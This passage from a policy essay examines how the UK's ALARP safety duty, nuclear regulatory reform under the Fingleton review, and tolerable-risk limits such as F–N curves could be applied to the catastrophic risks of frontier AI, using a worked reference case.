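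The operator then compares its precautions with established good practice, which in most cases is enough to decide whether they are adequate. HSE defines good practice as the standards it has judged to satisfy the law when applied properly to a relevant case. It makes this judgement after consulting employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. The strongest source is an Approved Code of Practice, which has a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance ranks next, followed by other written standards and then an industry's unwritten practices. An operator may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

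Good practice only has to be good enough, and inspectors aren't supposed to demand the best. If a few companies exceed the normal standard, HSE doesn't treat their higher standard as the legal minimum until the regulator has evaluated and recognised it. A company that exceeds the recognised standard may also drop back to it.

Where good practice gives no guidance, the operator has to justify rejecting any further measure, but it can often do this without numbers. It must adopt a cheap measure that would clearly remove a lot of risk, and it probably needn't adopt a very expensive one that would make only a marginal difference. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for less obvious cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technology. ONR says that most ALARP demonstrations don't need it, and won't accept it as the only argument.

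The formula is only a small part of how ALARP works. Much of the duty would still apply even if nobody could estimate the risk precisely, because an inspector could ask what else a company could do to reduce it and why it hasn't done so.

### Working the reference case

When an operator does calculate, it must adopt a measure if

cost < disproportion factor × expected deaths averted × value of preventing a fatality

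Older HSE documents value preventing a fatality at about £1 million (in the note for inspectors of hazardous installations) and £1.65 million for 2008 (in the withdrawn guidance). Prices and incomes have risen since then, so the reference case uses a round £2 million.

The safeguard in the reference case averts an expected 0.5 deaths a year. At £2 million per death averted, that benefit is worth £1 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must install the safeguard if it costs less than £10 million a year.

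HSE does the same calculation in a different order. Suppose the safeguard costs £6 million a year and prevents an average of half a death a year. It then costs £12 million for each death prevented, which is six times the £2 million value of preventing a death. The inspector has to decide whether six times is grossly disproportionate.

The idea that the answer should depend on the size of the risk goes back to *Edwards*, where Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to being broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. Between those points it relies on professional judgement. ONR's guide cites similar figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks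 to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher ones.

| Disproportion factor | Where HSE or Locke would use it | The safeguard is required if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest figure for risks close to broadly acceptable | £1 million a year |
| 2 | Low risks to the public | £2 million a year |
| 3 | Upper figure for risks to workers | £3 million a year |
| 10 | High risks to the public | £10 million a year |

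Almost any row of the table could apply to the reference case. The risk to any one person is far inside the broadly acceptable region, where HSE's withdrawn guidance set the factor at zero as long as the operator followed good practice. But the number of people who could die at once makes a factor of 10 or more a strong candidate. HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could cause a major disaster, so the higher figure seems closer to what HSE intends. The choice is still a judgement, and here it changes the answer more than any plausible dispute over the value of a life would.

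The calculation also depends on which harms the developer includes. Where an accident would affect people outside the site, ONR says it is usually appropriate to add clean-up costs and wider social and economic damage. Suppose the catastrophe would also do £100 billion of economic damage. Reducing its yearly probability by 1 in 20,000 would then prevent an expected £5 million of damage a year. Adding the £1 million value of the lives brings the total benefit to £6 million a year, and if the factor of 10 applies to all of it, the developer must spend up to £60 million a year.

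ONR lets an operator count lost profit as well as the direct cost of a measure. This could matter a great deal for AI companies, since some safeguards delay a release. Suppose a model would earn £1 billion of profit during a single year on the market. If building the safeguard takes an extra two weeks and those sales are lost for good, the delay costs about £38 million, nearly four times the £10 million limit. Under ALARP, the developer could then release the model without the safeguard. The answer might change if the delay only postponed the sales, because ONR doesn't let operators inflate their costs.

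The courts considered a much smaller version of this problem in *Latimer v AEC* (1953). A flood had left an oily film on a large factory's floor. The company spread all the sawdust it had, but a worker slipped on an untreated patch and crushed his ankle, and the trial judge held that the company should have closed the factory. The House of Lords disagreed. It accepted that a grave enough danger could oblige an employer to stop work, but said nobody had shown that this one was. ONR similarly expects an operator to shut down an ageing plant if the risk becomes intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. A duty based on ALARP could therefore require an AI company to pause, though probably not over a risk the size of the one in the reference case.

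Whether a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate can also depend on whether it is judged alone or with others. HSE wants operators to compare every option and combination of options with the same starting point. Suppose a second safeguard would halve whatever risk remained after the first. Together they would avert 0.75 expected deaths, so at a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £15 million on the pair. If the first costs £3 million and the second £8 million, their combined cost of £11 million is well within that limit. But the second safeguard averts only 0.25 additional expected deaths, a benefit worth £500,000, and costs sixteen times that amount. The developer could reasonably call this grossly disproportionate, and the inspector could reasonably reply that the cost of the whole package is not.

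HSE says that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even for chemical plants. In the reference case, a tenfold error would move the £10 million limit to £1 million or £100 million. HSE therefore makes uncertainty count against the operator. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, operators should adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. HSE applies the precautionary principle where there is good reason to fear serious harm but the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. Frontier AI fits that description well. Under HSE's approach, a developer with a very uncertain risk estimate would find it harder to justify refusing a safeguard than one with a reliable estimate that the risk was low.

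### Proposals to use the test for AI

Europe has debated whether AI companies should be allowed to weigh costs against safety. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required companies to reduce the risks of "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this was unworkable because a company can always add one more precaution. They defend a standard of "reasonableness", taken mainly from negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and how much less useful they would make the system.

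Their main evidence comes from medical devices. An international standard for device makers had treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers consider costs. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule forbidding companies to consider cost may only encourage them to hide that they do.

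The evidence for this is thin, mostly a paper from the certifiers' industry group and advice on consultants' websites, but the mechanism is plausible. Under ALARP a company has to show its calculation to an inspector, who can challenge the numbers, and this is an advantage over a strict-sounding rule that companies quietly ignore.

Reasonableness differs slightly from ALARP, however. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want to avoid obvious disproportion in either direction, so a company could object to a precaution that cost clearly more than it was worth. ALARP is biased towards safety and requires some such precautions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also take seriously the objection that engineers would be making political judgements about acceptable risk while working for companies that profit from lower costs. They would give regulators and affected people a say in those judgements. ALARP relies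 on a similar check, because HSE and ONR can reject an operator's reasoning and the courts make the final decision.

The final Article 9, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Companies must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", with no reference to cost. But the article covers only risks that a company can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or by providing technical information, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged", but the final text omits "reasonably" there. A company could argue from this text that cost matters, and a regulator could argue that it doesn't. Article 9 doesn't directly govern frontier models, which have separate rules and the Code of Practice.

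A British nuclear operator is expected to show that its risks are ALARP through a safety case, which Google DeepMind has also adopted for its own framework. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the research on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name without following the method. These studies tend to assess whether a finished model is safe to release, and to rely on tests that find nothing wrong. In aviation, by contrast, engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions taken throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

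This criticism fits the logic of ALARP. A developer that waits until a week before release to ask what more it could do has lost some of its best options, such as changing the training data, and the others will cost more because they now delay a finished product. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Asking for a list of rejected safeguards, with a reason for each, might make paper safety harder, because an outside expert could spot an obvious omission without reassessing the whole model.

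They are less enthusiastic about some AI researchers' suggestion to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases belong to a system in which the regulator sets goals and the operator chooses how to meet them. British regulators do write standards, though, and expect operators to follow them unless they can justify an alternative.

### Good practice in a field that changes every few months

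Good practice settles most ALARP decisions in ordinary workplaces, but it would settle fewer in frontier AI. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, the detailed ALARP guidance is for work so unusual that good practice isn't yet established, or work that carries a risk of disaster. Frontier AI meets both conditions. ONR likewise treats good practice as only a starting point for novel technologies.

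One problem is that regulators may update their guidance too slowly for AI. HSE builds good practice by consensus, and ONR's ALARP guide of October 2025 isn't due for another review until January 2029. By contrast, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. A code that named a particular filter or test could be obsolete before the regulator had finished consulting on it.

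Anthropic's ASL-3 protections wouldn't automatically become the standard for its competitors, and Anthropic could relax them to any lower standard the regulator recognised. But once one company has used a safeguard, everyone can see that it is possible and perhaps roughly what it costs. A competitor would then struggle to show that the same safeguard was grossly disproportionate for a similar model.

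The companies also couldn't protect themselves by all doing equally little. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1952), a window cleaner fell 27 feet when a sash window closed on his fingers. His employers said that all window cleaners worked this way. The House of Lords still found them negligent, because they could have told their workers to test the windows and given them wedges to keep the sashes open. The Lords didn't require safety belts or ladders, because there was too little evidence that these were generally practicable. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cheap AI safeguard that would prevent an obvious danger, even if no developer had adopted it.

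A regulator could also choose practices that go out of date more slowly than the technology. ONR counts training, inspection schedules and methods of risk analysis as "practices", as well as equipment. For frontier AI, the equivalents might be testing every model before release, requiring more than one person to approve access to its weights, and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks within a set number of days. The techniques could change every month without changing the requirements.

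The ALARP duty continues after a plant opens, and operators have to reconsider their precautions as knowledge and technology improve. HSE accepts that modern equipment may be too expensive to fit to an old plant. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, adding a better filter later may be fairly cheap, so the developer would find it hard to justify not doing so. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't add safeguards to the copies or take them back. It would therefore have to decide before release what was reasonably practicable, including whether to release the weights at all.

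## What has ALARP produced in British nuclear power?

Britain's nuclear operators have worked under the ALARP duty for half a century. They answer to specialist inspectors, have an excellent safety record, and can estimate their risks far better than an AI developer can. But building a reactor in Britain has become slow and very expensive, and in February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear projects without making them less safe.

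John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, chaired the taskforce. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible or the cost disproportionate. He found that operators and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. He wanted people to speak openly, so he doesn't cite the evidence behind his case studies, and outsiders can't check them. But the regulator accepts much of his diagnosis. Paul Fyfe, a director at ONR, told MPs in April that an earlier academic survey of ONR's culture had found very similar problems (transcript of the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap*, 2026). He said people had sometimes looked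 for perfection when something less would have been good enough.

### A target far below everyday exposure

ONR's Basic Safety Objective for people outside a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts a year, comes from combining two numbers. HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable. The "linear no-threshold" model, which is the international standard in radiation protection, assumes that every dose carries some risk of fatal cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, by 5 percent per sievert. The dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is therefore

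0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural background radiation and medical procedures. That is 135 times the objective. In Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, the average is 8.3. A transatlantic flight delivers about 0.08, as much as four years at the objective. If the linear model is right, the average yearly dose carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which HSE would call unacceptable if an employer imposed it on the public.

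This comparison doesn't prove the objective is too strict. People can't avoid most background radiation, and they accept medical scans because the scans help them, whereas a plant's neighbours bear a risk from someone else's business. Fingleton's comparison with other authorities is a stronger argument. The UK Health Security Agency and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the framework most countries follow, recommend planning for no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from any single source. Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for between 0.1 and 0.3.

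The history of the targets also supports the charge that standards ratchet upward. When the nuclear inspectorate revised its principles in 2006, it lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, so the industry's good performance led to a stricter standard for the next plant. ONR has acknowledged that estimates of the risk hadn't changed significantly. A Basic Safety Objective marks the level of risk that is broadly acceptable, and people don't become less willing to accept a risk because operators have got better at reducing it. Falling doses might have shown that protection had become cheaper, which would be a good reason to expect more of it under ALARP, but not to lower the objective.

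Defenders of the system reply that the objectives are not binding and only guide inspectors on when to stop pressing an operator. Fingleton answers that ONR's principles also describe them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that both inspectors and operators treat them as targets.

### The lifting limit and the filters

Established good practice can tighten in the same way, despite HSE's rule that one company's higher standard doesn't bind other companies. Fingleton found that in the nuclear industry the newest plant and its safety case often become the benchmark for the next, whether or not the risk has grown. Designers then treat the benchmark as compulsory because they expect that to be the easiest way to get approval.

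Hitachi-GE submitted the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an already proven design, for the regulators' review of new reactors. The reactor's spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard in boiling water reactors. Hitachi-GE argued that this arrangement was ALARP and pointed to experience abroad.

Some ONR inspectors disagreed. Sizewell B, Britain's newest nuclear power station, had a lifting limit of 30 centimetres, and they cited this as good practice although the two designs were fundamentally different. They raised alternatives including a second lifting system, ramps and major changes to the building. One of the ramps would have needed a structure 230 metres long, which would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. According to Fingleton, the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design,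 but only after the challenge had taken a great deal of time and money.

ALARP led to the right decision in the end, if Fingleton's account is fair. The test allowed Hitachi-GE to refuse a disproportionate measure, and it did. But the company still had to bear the cost of the argument, and would have even if every inspector had acted reasonably.

During the same review, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area, a change it perhaps should have resisted. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says that it cut emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. He gives no price, but the value of the filters can be roughly estimated. The limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year, so the saving is 0.0001 millisieverts. Under the linear model, this reduces a person's risk of dying by 5 in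 a billion. At the £2 million per death averted used for the reference case, that is worth a penny a year per person, or 10 pence with a disproportion factor of 10. Even if 100,000 people each received the full benefit, ALARP would require the company to spend no more than £10,000 a year.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses across large populations, because the linear model is very uncertain at such low doses. But even if the model understated the danger tenfold, the limit would be only £100,000 a year.

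### Why operators didn't push back

In theory, ALARP limits how much safety work it requires. As the remaining risk shrinks, so does the benefit of removing it, until the next measure costs too much to justify. Requirements can keep tightening past that point only if nobody does the calculation or nobody is willing to rely on it.

Fingleton found that nuclear operators use detailed probabilistic models to estimate how much a measure would reduce risk, but seldom compare that benefit with the cost. They make a large majority of their ALARP arguments in words rather than figures, so an operator finds it hard to show that an inspector's request goes too far. Fingleton also found that an inspector can say a proposal isn't good enough without saying what would be, because the law leaves the operator to work that out.

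The operators also had little reason to argue with the regulator. Many expected an extra safety measure to cost less than a dispute, and some newcomers feared for their reputations. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so the financial pressure to cut costs is weak. One operator told the taskforce that it had passed up modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it, though the regulator said nobody had asked.

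Operators that do push back can succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

Frontier AI companies would probably behave differently. They compete fiercely, and a few weeks' delay can cost them far more than a dispute with an inspector, so they have a strong incentive to contest an expensive safeguard. The danger may be that the regulator concedes too easily. Still, the British experience suggests that a regulator should ask for figures on cost as well as risk, since either side can exploit an argument made only in words.

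### How disproportionate is too disproportionate?

An operator that does calculate has another difficulty, because lawyers disagree about how far the cost must exceed the benefit. HSE and ONR apply the test of gross disproportion from the *Edwards* case. But in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about hearing damage from factory noise, Lord Mance called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which requires an employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether this remark is binding. In the reference case, dropping gross disproportion could cut the maximum the developer must spend on its safeguard from £10 million a year to £1 million.

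Fingleton's eighth recommendation would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Regulations under the 1974 Act would require operators and courts to consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, how many people it could hurt and how badly, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. They would also have to consider whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity".

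The last of these would be a significant change, since ALARP doesn't explicitly count an activity's benefits to society. Fingleton calculates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and those emissions harm health too. An AI company could similarly argue that a safeguard is disproportionate because it delays a model useful for medical research, and it could sometimes be right. But a model's benefits are about as hard to estimate as its dangers, and the company would profit from the release.

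In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, rather than remove the phrase as Fingleton wanted. Ministers planned to consult by the summer, to make sure that any change maintained protection for workers and the public, and to finish by the end of the year.

Nail (2025), a lawyer, wrote in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that Fingleton's proposal, though intended for reactors, had important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) similarly warns that the change could alter the test for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. A chemical plant, for example, could then have a weaker safety duty because of a change made to address the expense of reactors.

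### Who decides when to stop

Fingleton's sixth recommendation deals with the ratchet more directly. He wanted the government, not regulators, to define tolerable risk, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Ministers would then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. He considered a fixed "safe harbour", a dose below which an operator would always be treated as compliant, but preferred a presumption regulators could override.

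The UK government responded by promising an independent expert panel, due to report by June 2026, that would define the terms for the nuclear industry. The government ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's three regions of risk. It did not issue a direction, but said it would take further action if the panel's work didn't achieve what Fingleton intended.

The work has fallen behind. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. Wangmo reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the reforms, but the government had published very little about it by late July. Britain has since changed its prime minister and chancellor. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators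 set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported in September that the government still expected to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time.

ONR has moved faster. It has published a policy reminding inspectors that "relevant good practice" is a regulator's concept, not one prescribed by law. Its consultation on new principles closed on September 18, and it expects the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

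The proposed off-site level of 0.1 millisieverts a year, up from 0.02, would no longer follow from the original calculation. Under the linear model, 0.1 millisieverts carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the boundary that ONR's draft still gives for broadly acceptable risk. ONR justifies the new figure by citing the doses people could receive around nuclear sites, the accuracy with which instruments can measure them, and what existing and modern plants achieve. These are sensible reasons for deciding where inspectors should spend their time, but they don't show how much risk the public accepts.

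The new level would restrain inspectors, but operators would still have their legal duty, and some in industry would like more relief. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* proposes a threshold below which any risk would automatically be ALARP, with a single line of justification being enough.

### What the critics fear

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for reform. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026, republished by nuclear-news), they argue that the government relies on assumption instead of evidence, plays down the safety risks and denies that it faces any trade-off. They suspect that a less visible motive is the cost of maintaining the industrial base for Britain's nuclear submarines.

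Supporters tend to deny the trade-off. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer on Fingleton's taskforce, told the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee that "complexity is not safety" and that none of the recommendations would make reactors less safe. Fyfe said that ONR's standards would remain and that they followed international practice. When one MP complained that ONR made ageing reactors prove they could survive a 1-in-10,000-year earthquake and shut down without their backup systems, Fyfe defended the approach, saying that other countries do broadly the same.

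The safety record can't settle this disagreement, because serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a good record is consistent with the precautions being either essential or wasteful. The evidence that precautions are wasteful is fairly strong for those against tiny routine doses, where the possible benefit is small even on cautious assumptions. It is weaker for protection against major accidents, so a reform that treated the two alike could remove precautions that matter.

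The United States is moving further and faster than Britain. Its rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP, obliges companies to reduce doses below the legal limits where they can. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing it with a graded approach based on risk and operational circumstances (Dobkin, 2026, *US looking at easing restrictions on radiation exposure*). Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, called ALARA a fair idea that in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent protection (interviewed in Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Campaigners object that the Commission's draft analysis lists greater exposure of workers and the public among the benefits (Beyond Nuclear International, 2026, *Reframing radiation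 exposure as a "benefit"*). The change was still a proposal in mid-November.

### Would a stopping point work for AI?

A British regulator of frontier AI could try to avoid the ratchet by announcing in advance the level of risk at which it would stop asking for more safeguards. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), now awaiting publication, sets such a level at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident killing 100 or more people. Inspectors would stop pressing a site for improvements once its risk fell below that level, and would regard a risk above 1 in 100,000 per year as unacceptable.

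The reference case's risk of 1 in 10,000 is ten times the higher figure, and the safeguard would only reduce it to five times that figure. A nuclear site in that position would have to show that it had no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and ONR would consider shutting it down. This is much harsher than the cost-benefit calculation, under which the developer would only have to buy a safeguard costing up to £10 million a year.

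ONR also requires the estimate of the risk to be credible. A nuclear operator can often meet this requirement with a detailed model of its plant. An AI developer that could place its risk only somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million couldn't show that it had reached the stopping point, however safe its model was. The regulator could then keep asking for more safeguards indefinitely. More likely, both sides would settle on something easier to measure, such as a score on a biology test, and come to treat it as the line between enough safety and too little, much as nuclear operators did with 0.02 millisieverts. The developer would then be working to a capability threshold again, even though the law was supposed to make its safeguards rise with the risk.

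## How could a tolerated level of AI risk be set and shared out?

ONR's proposed stopping point is an explicit limit, a number for how often an accident of a given size may happen. For accidents that could kill many people, regulators often draw such limits on an F–N curve, a graph of how often accidents killing N or more people are expected. The number of deaths, N, runs along the bottom and the yearly frequency, F, runs up the side. An operator plots its own estimates and compares them with a limit line, which has the formula

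F(N) = k / Nᵃ

The constant *k* sets the height of the line and *a* sets how steeply it falls. Engineers usually plot it on logarithmic scales, where it is a straight line with a slope of −*a*. At a slope of −1, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. At −2 they must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in an aversion to large disasters.

Baybutt (2012), in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, explains that a slope of −1 on these lines already builds in some aversion to large accidents, because F counts every accident that kills N people or more. If F halves each time N doubles, accidents killing exactly N people become about four times rarer with each doubling. Early users of the lines thought this slope was neutral between one large accident and many small ones.

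### Where the existing limits came from

Under the British limit, set out in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. HSE studied the danger, the sites became safer, and Parliament discussed the results. Ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about existing plants, and not necessarily the risk local people would have chosen.

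HSE has attached the same frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, to accidents of very different sizes. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives this as the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at Canvey after the improvements there. An appendix describes a study of dangerous goods in transport that started from the Canvey figure and set the limit at 1 in 5,000 for 500 deaths. By 2001 the same frequency applied to 50 deaths, which made the limit ten times stricter.

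The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals that compared the risks of nuclear power with everyday risks. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. The 0.1 percent limit was a judgement, and many in the industry had wanted 1 percent. The goals weren't regulations, but they influenced which improvements the NRC required at existing plants.

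Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour started from accident statistics. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that rule-makers attributed 10 percent of accidents to failures of aircraft systems, or about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours. To improve on this, they set a target of less than one accident in every 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and split this risk budget equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion.

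According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators mainly set limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, and many now share a limit of one in a million a year for the risk to a single person. Their limits for large accidents vary far more. For an accident killing 1,000 people, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year.

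HSE found that people want the risks others impose on them to be much lower than the risks they choose. This also makes it hard to infer a limit from people's behaviour, because regulators have to decide how much lower imposed risks should be, and the behaviour doesn't show that.

### The reference case against the limits

HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites extended the 50-death limit at a slope of −1. For the 10,000 deaths in the reference case, this gives

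F(10,000) = 1/5,000 × 50/10,000 = 1 in 1 million a year

The reference case, at 1 in 10,000 a year, is 100 times this limit, and would still be 50 times the limit with its safeguard. The guidance set the boundary of broadly acceptable risk 100 times lower than the limit, at 1 in 100 million a year. Other starting points and slopes give very different limits.

| Limit line | Yearly chance allowed for 10,000 deaths | Reference case |
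|---|---|---|
| British, from 500 deaths, slope −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times over |
| British, from 50 deaths, slope −1 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times over |
| British, from 50 deaths, slope −2 | 1 in 200 million | 20,000 times over |
| Swiss, from 1,000 deaths, slope −1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 million times over |

The withdrawn guidance also offered a simpler test, which compares expected deaths. HSE preferred it because research had cast doubt on giving extra weight to large accidents in the formula. The test's upper boundary works out at about 0.075 expected deaths a year for a site. The reference case has one expected death a year, about 13 times that boundary.

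The reference case easily passed the test for individual risk, even when all the victims were British. If the victims could be anyone among the world's 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 8 billion a year, 8,000 times lower than the broadly acceptable level of one in a million.

The two measures disagree because individual risk depends on how many people share the danger:

individual risk = F × N / number of people exposed

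If the same catastrophe could kill only the residents of one town of 10,000 people, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. If the victims could be anyone in the world, each person's risk would be divided by 800,000, although the catastrophe would kill as many people and happen as often. An individual limit of one in a million would even permit a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, or 8,000 expected deaths a year.

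HSE has long recognised that a risk can require action even when its average level is low. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were endangering their tenants to avoid paying for simple checks. For frontier AI, which could kill many people who never agreed to the risk, societal risk seems a more relevant measure than average risk.

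The British line may still be the wrong limit for AI. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The Canvey debate did not consider how often the world should tolerate 10,000 deaths from software. The line also covers one site at a time. Suppose the world had 1,000 chemical sites, each on the line for 10,000 deaths. Together they would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, ten times the chance in the reference case. A model used in every country could arguably be given the allowance of one site or of many.

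A similar problem arose when the transport study extended its analysis from single ports to the whole country. The study multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled in Britain, and proposed extra scrutiny for any national risk that approached the resulting figure. HSE reports that the committee responsible couldn't decide whether a risk at that level was intolerable.

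Aviation limits accidents per flight-hour, so the total number of accidents can rise as people fly more. That unit would be worse for AI. If people used a model for 100 million hours a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one every ten days.

### Should AI companies have risk thresholds?

Like a tier, a risk threshold makes a company decide in advance how much danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that this guards against motivated reasoning, because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. A threshold also makes it harder for a company to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it.

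Thresholds stated in deaths or dollars can also make safety spending more consistent. A company might set capability thresholds for biology and hacking that look equally cautious but allow very different amounts of harm. A common unit could help it notice the difference and move money to the neglected danger. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would make this possible even without thresholds. They also argue that limiting risk is more flexible, because the regulator needn't specify safeguards that may soon be obsolete and companies have a reason to invent cheaper ones.

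Their main argument against thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. This is partly because no one has all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about terrorists and about society's weak points.

A fixed threshold also gives a company a reason to lower its risk estimate, which is easier when the estimate is more uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and assigning each a different step of an attack. For a biological weapon, one might estimate the chance that terrorists acquire the pathogen and another the chance that they release it successfully. This would make it harder for an assessor to aim for a convenient overall estimate, though the company could still choose the assessors.

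Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for its developer to foresee or answer for. This objection seems easier to answer, because a regulator can limit the threshold to certain harms. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold suits single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable. To the objection that nobody agrees on how much risk is acceptable, they reply that companies already make that decision whenever they release a model.

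Since the estimates are poor, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded its threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or it might have to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. A regulator could adopt this approach before the estimates were good enough for a strict limit, and give the threshold more weight if the estimates improved.

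Whoever sets a threshold also has to define which harms it covers and over what period. A threshold for biological attacks alone should be lower than one for all catastrophes, because it covers only part of the danger. A yearly limit fits the business calendar, but terrorists may need several years to develop a weapon, so an assessment that counted only harm within 12 months of a model's release would miss their attacks.

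Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, show that experienced engineers often get such details wrong. They found chemical companies comparing the risk of a single accident with limits meant for a person's total risk, and mixing individual and societal risk in one assessment. An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking ten kinds of catastrophe separately against a limit meant for their total, in which case every check could pass even if the total risk were almost ten times the limit.

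### From a tolerance to a test score

Engineers can't observe a yearly probability of catastrophe while they train a model, so Campos and colleagues propose translating the tolerated risk into two measurable proxies. These are a key risk indicator for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often they stop an attack.

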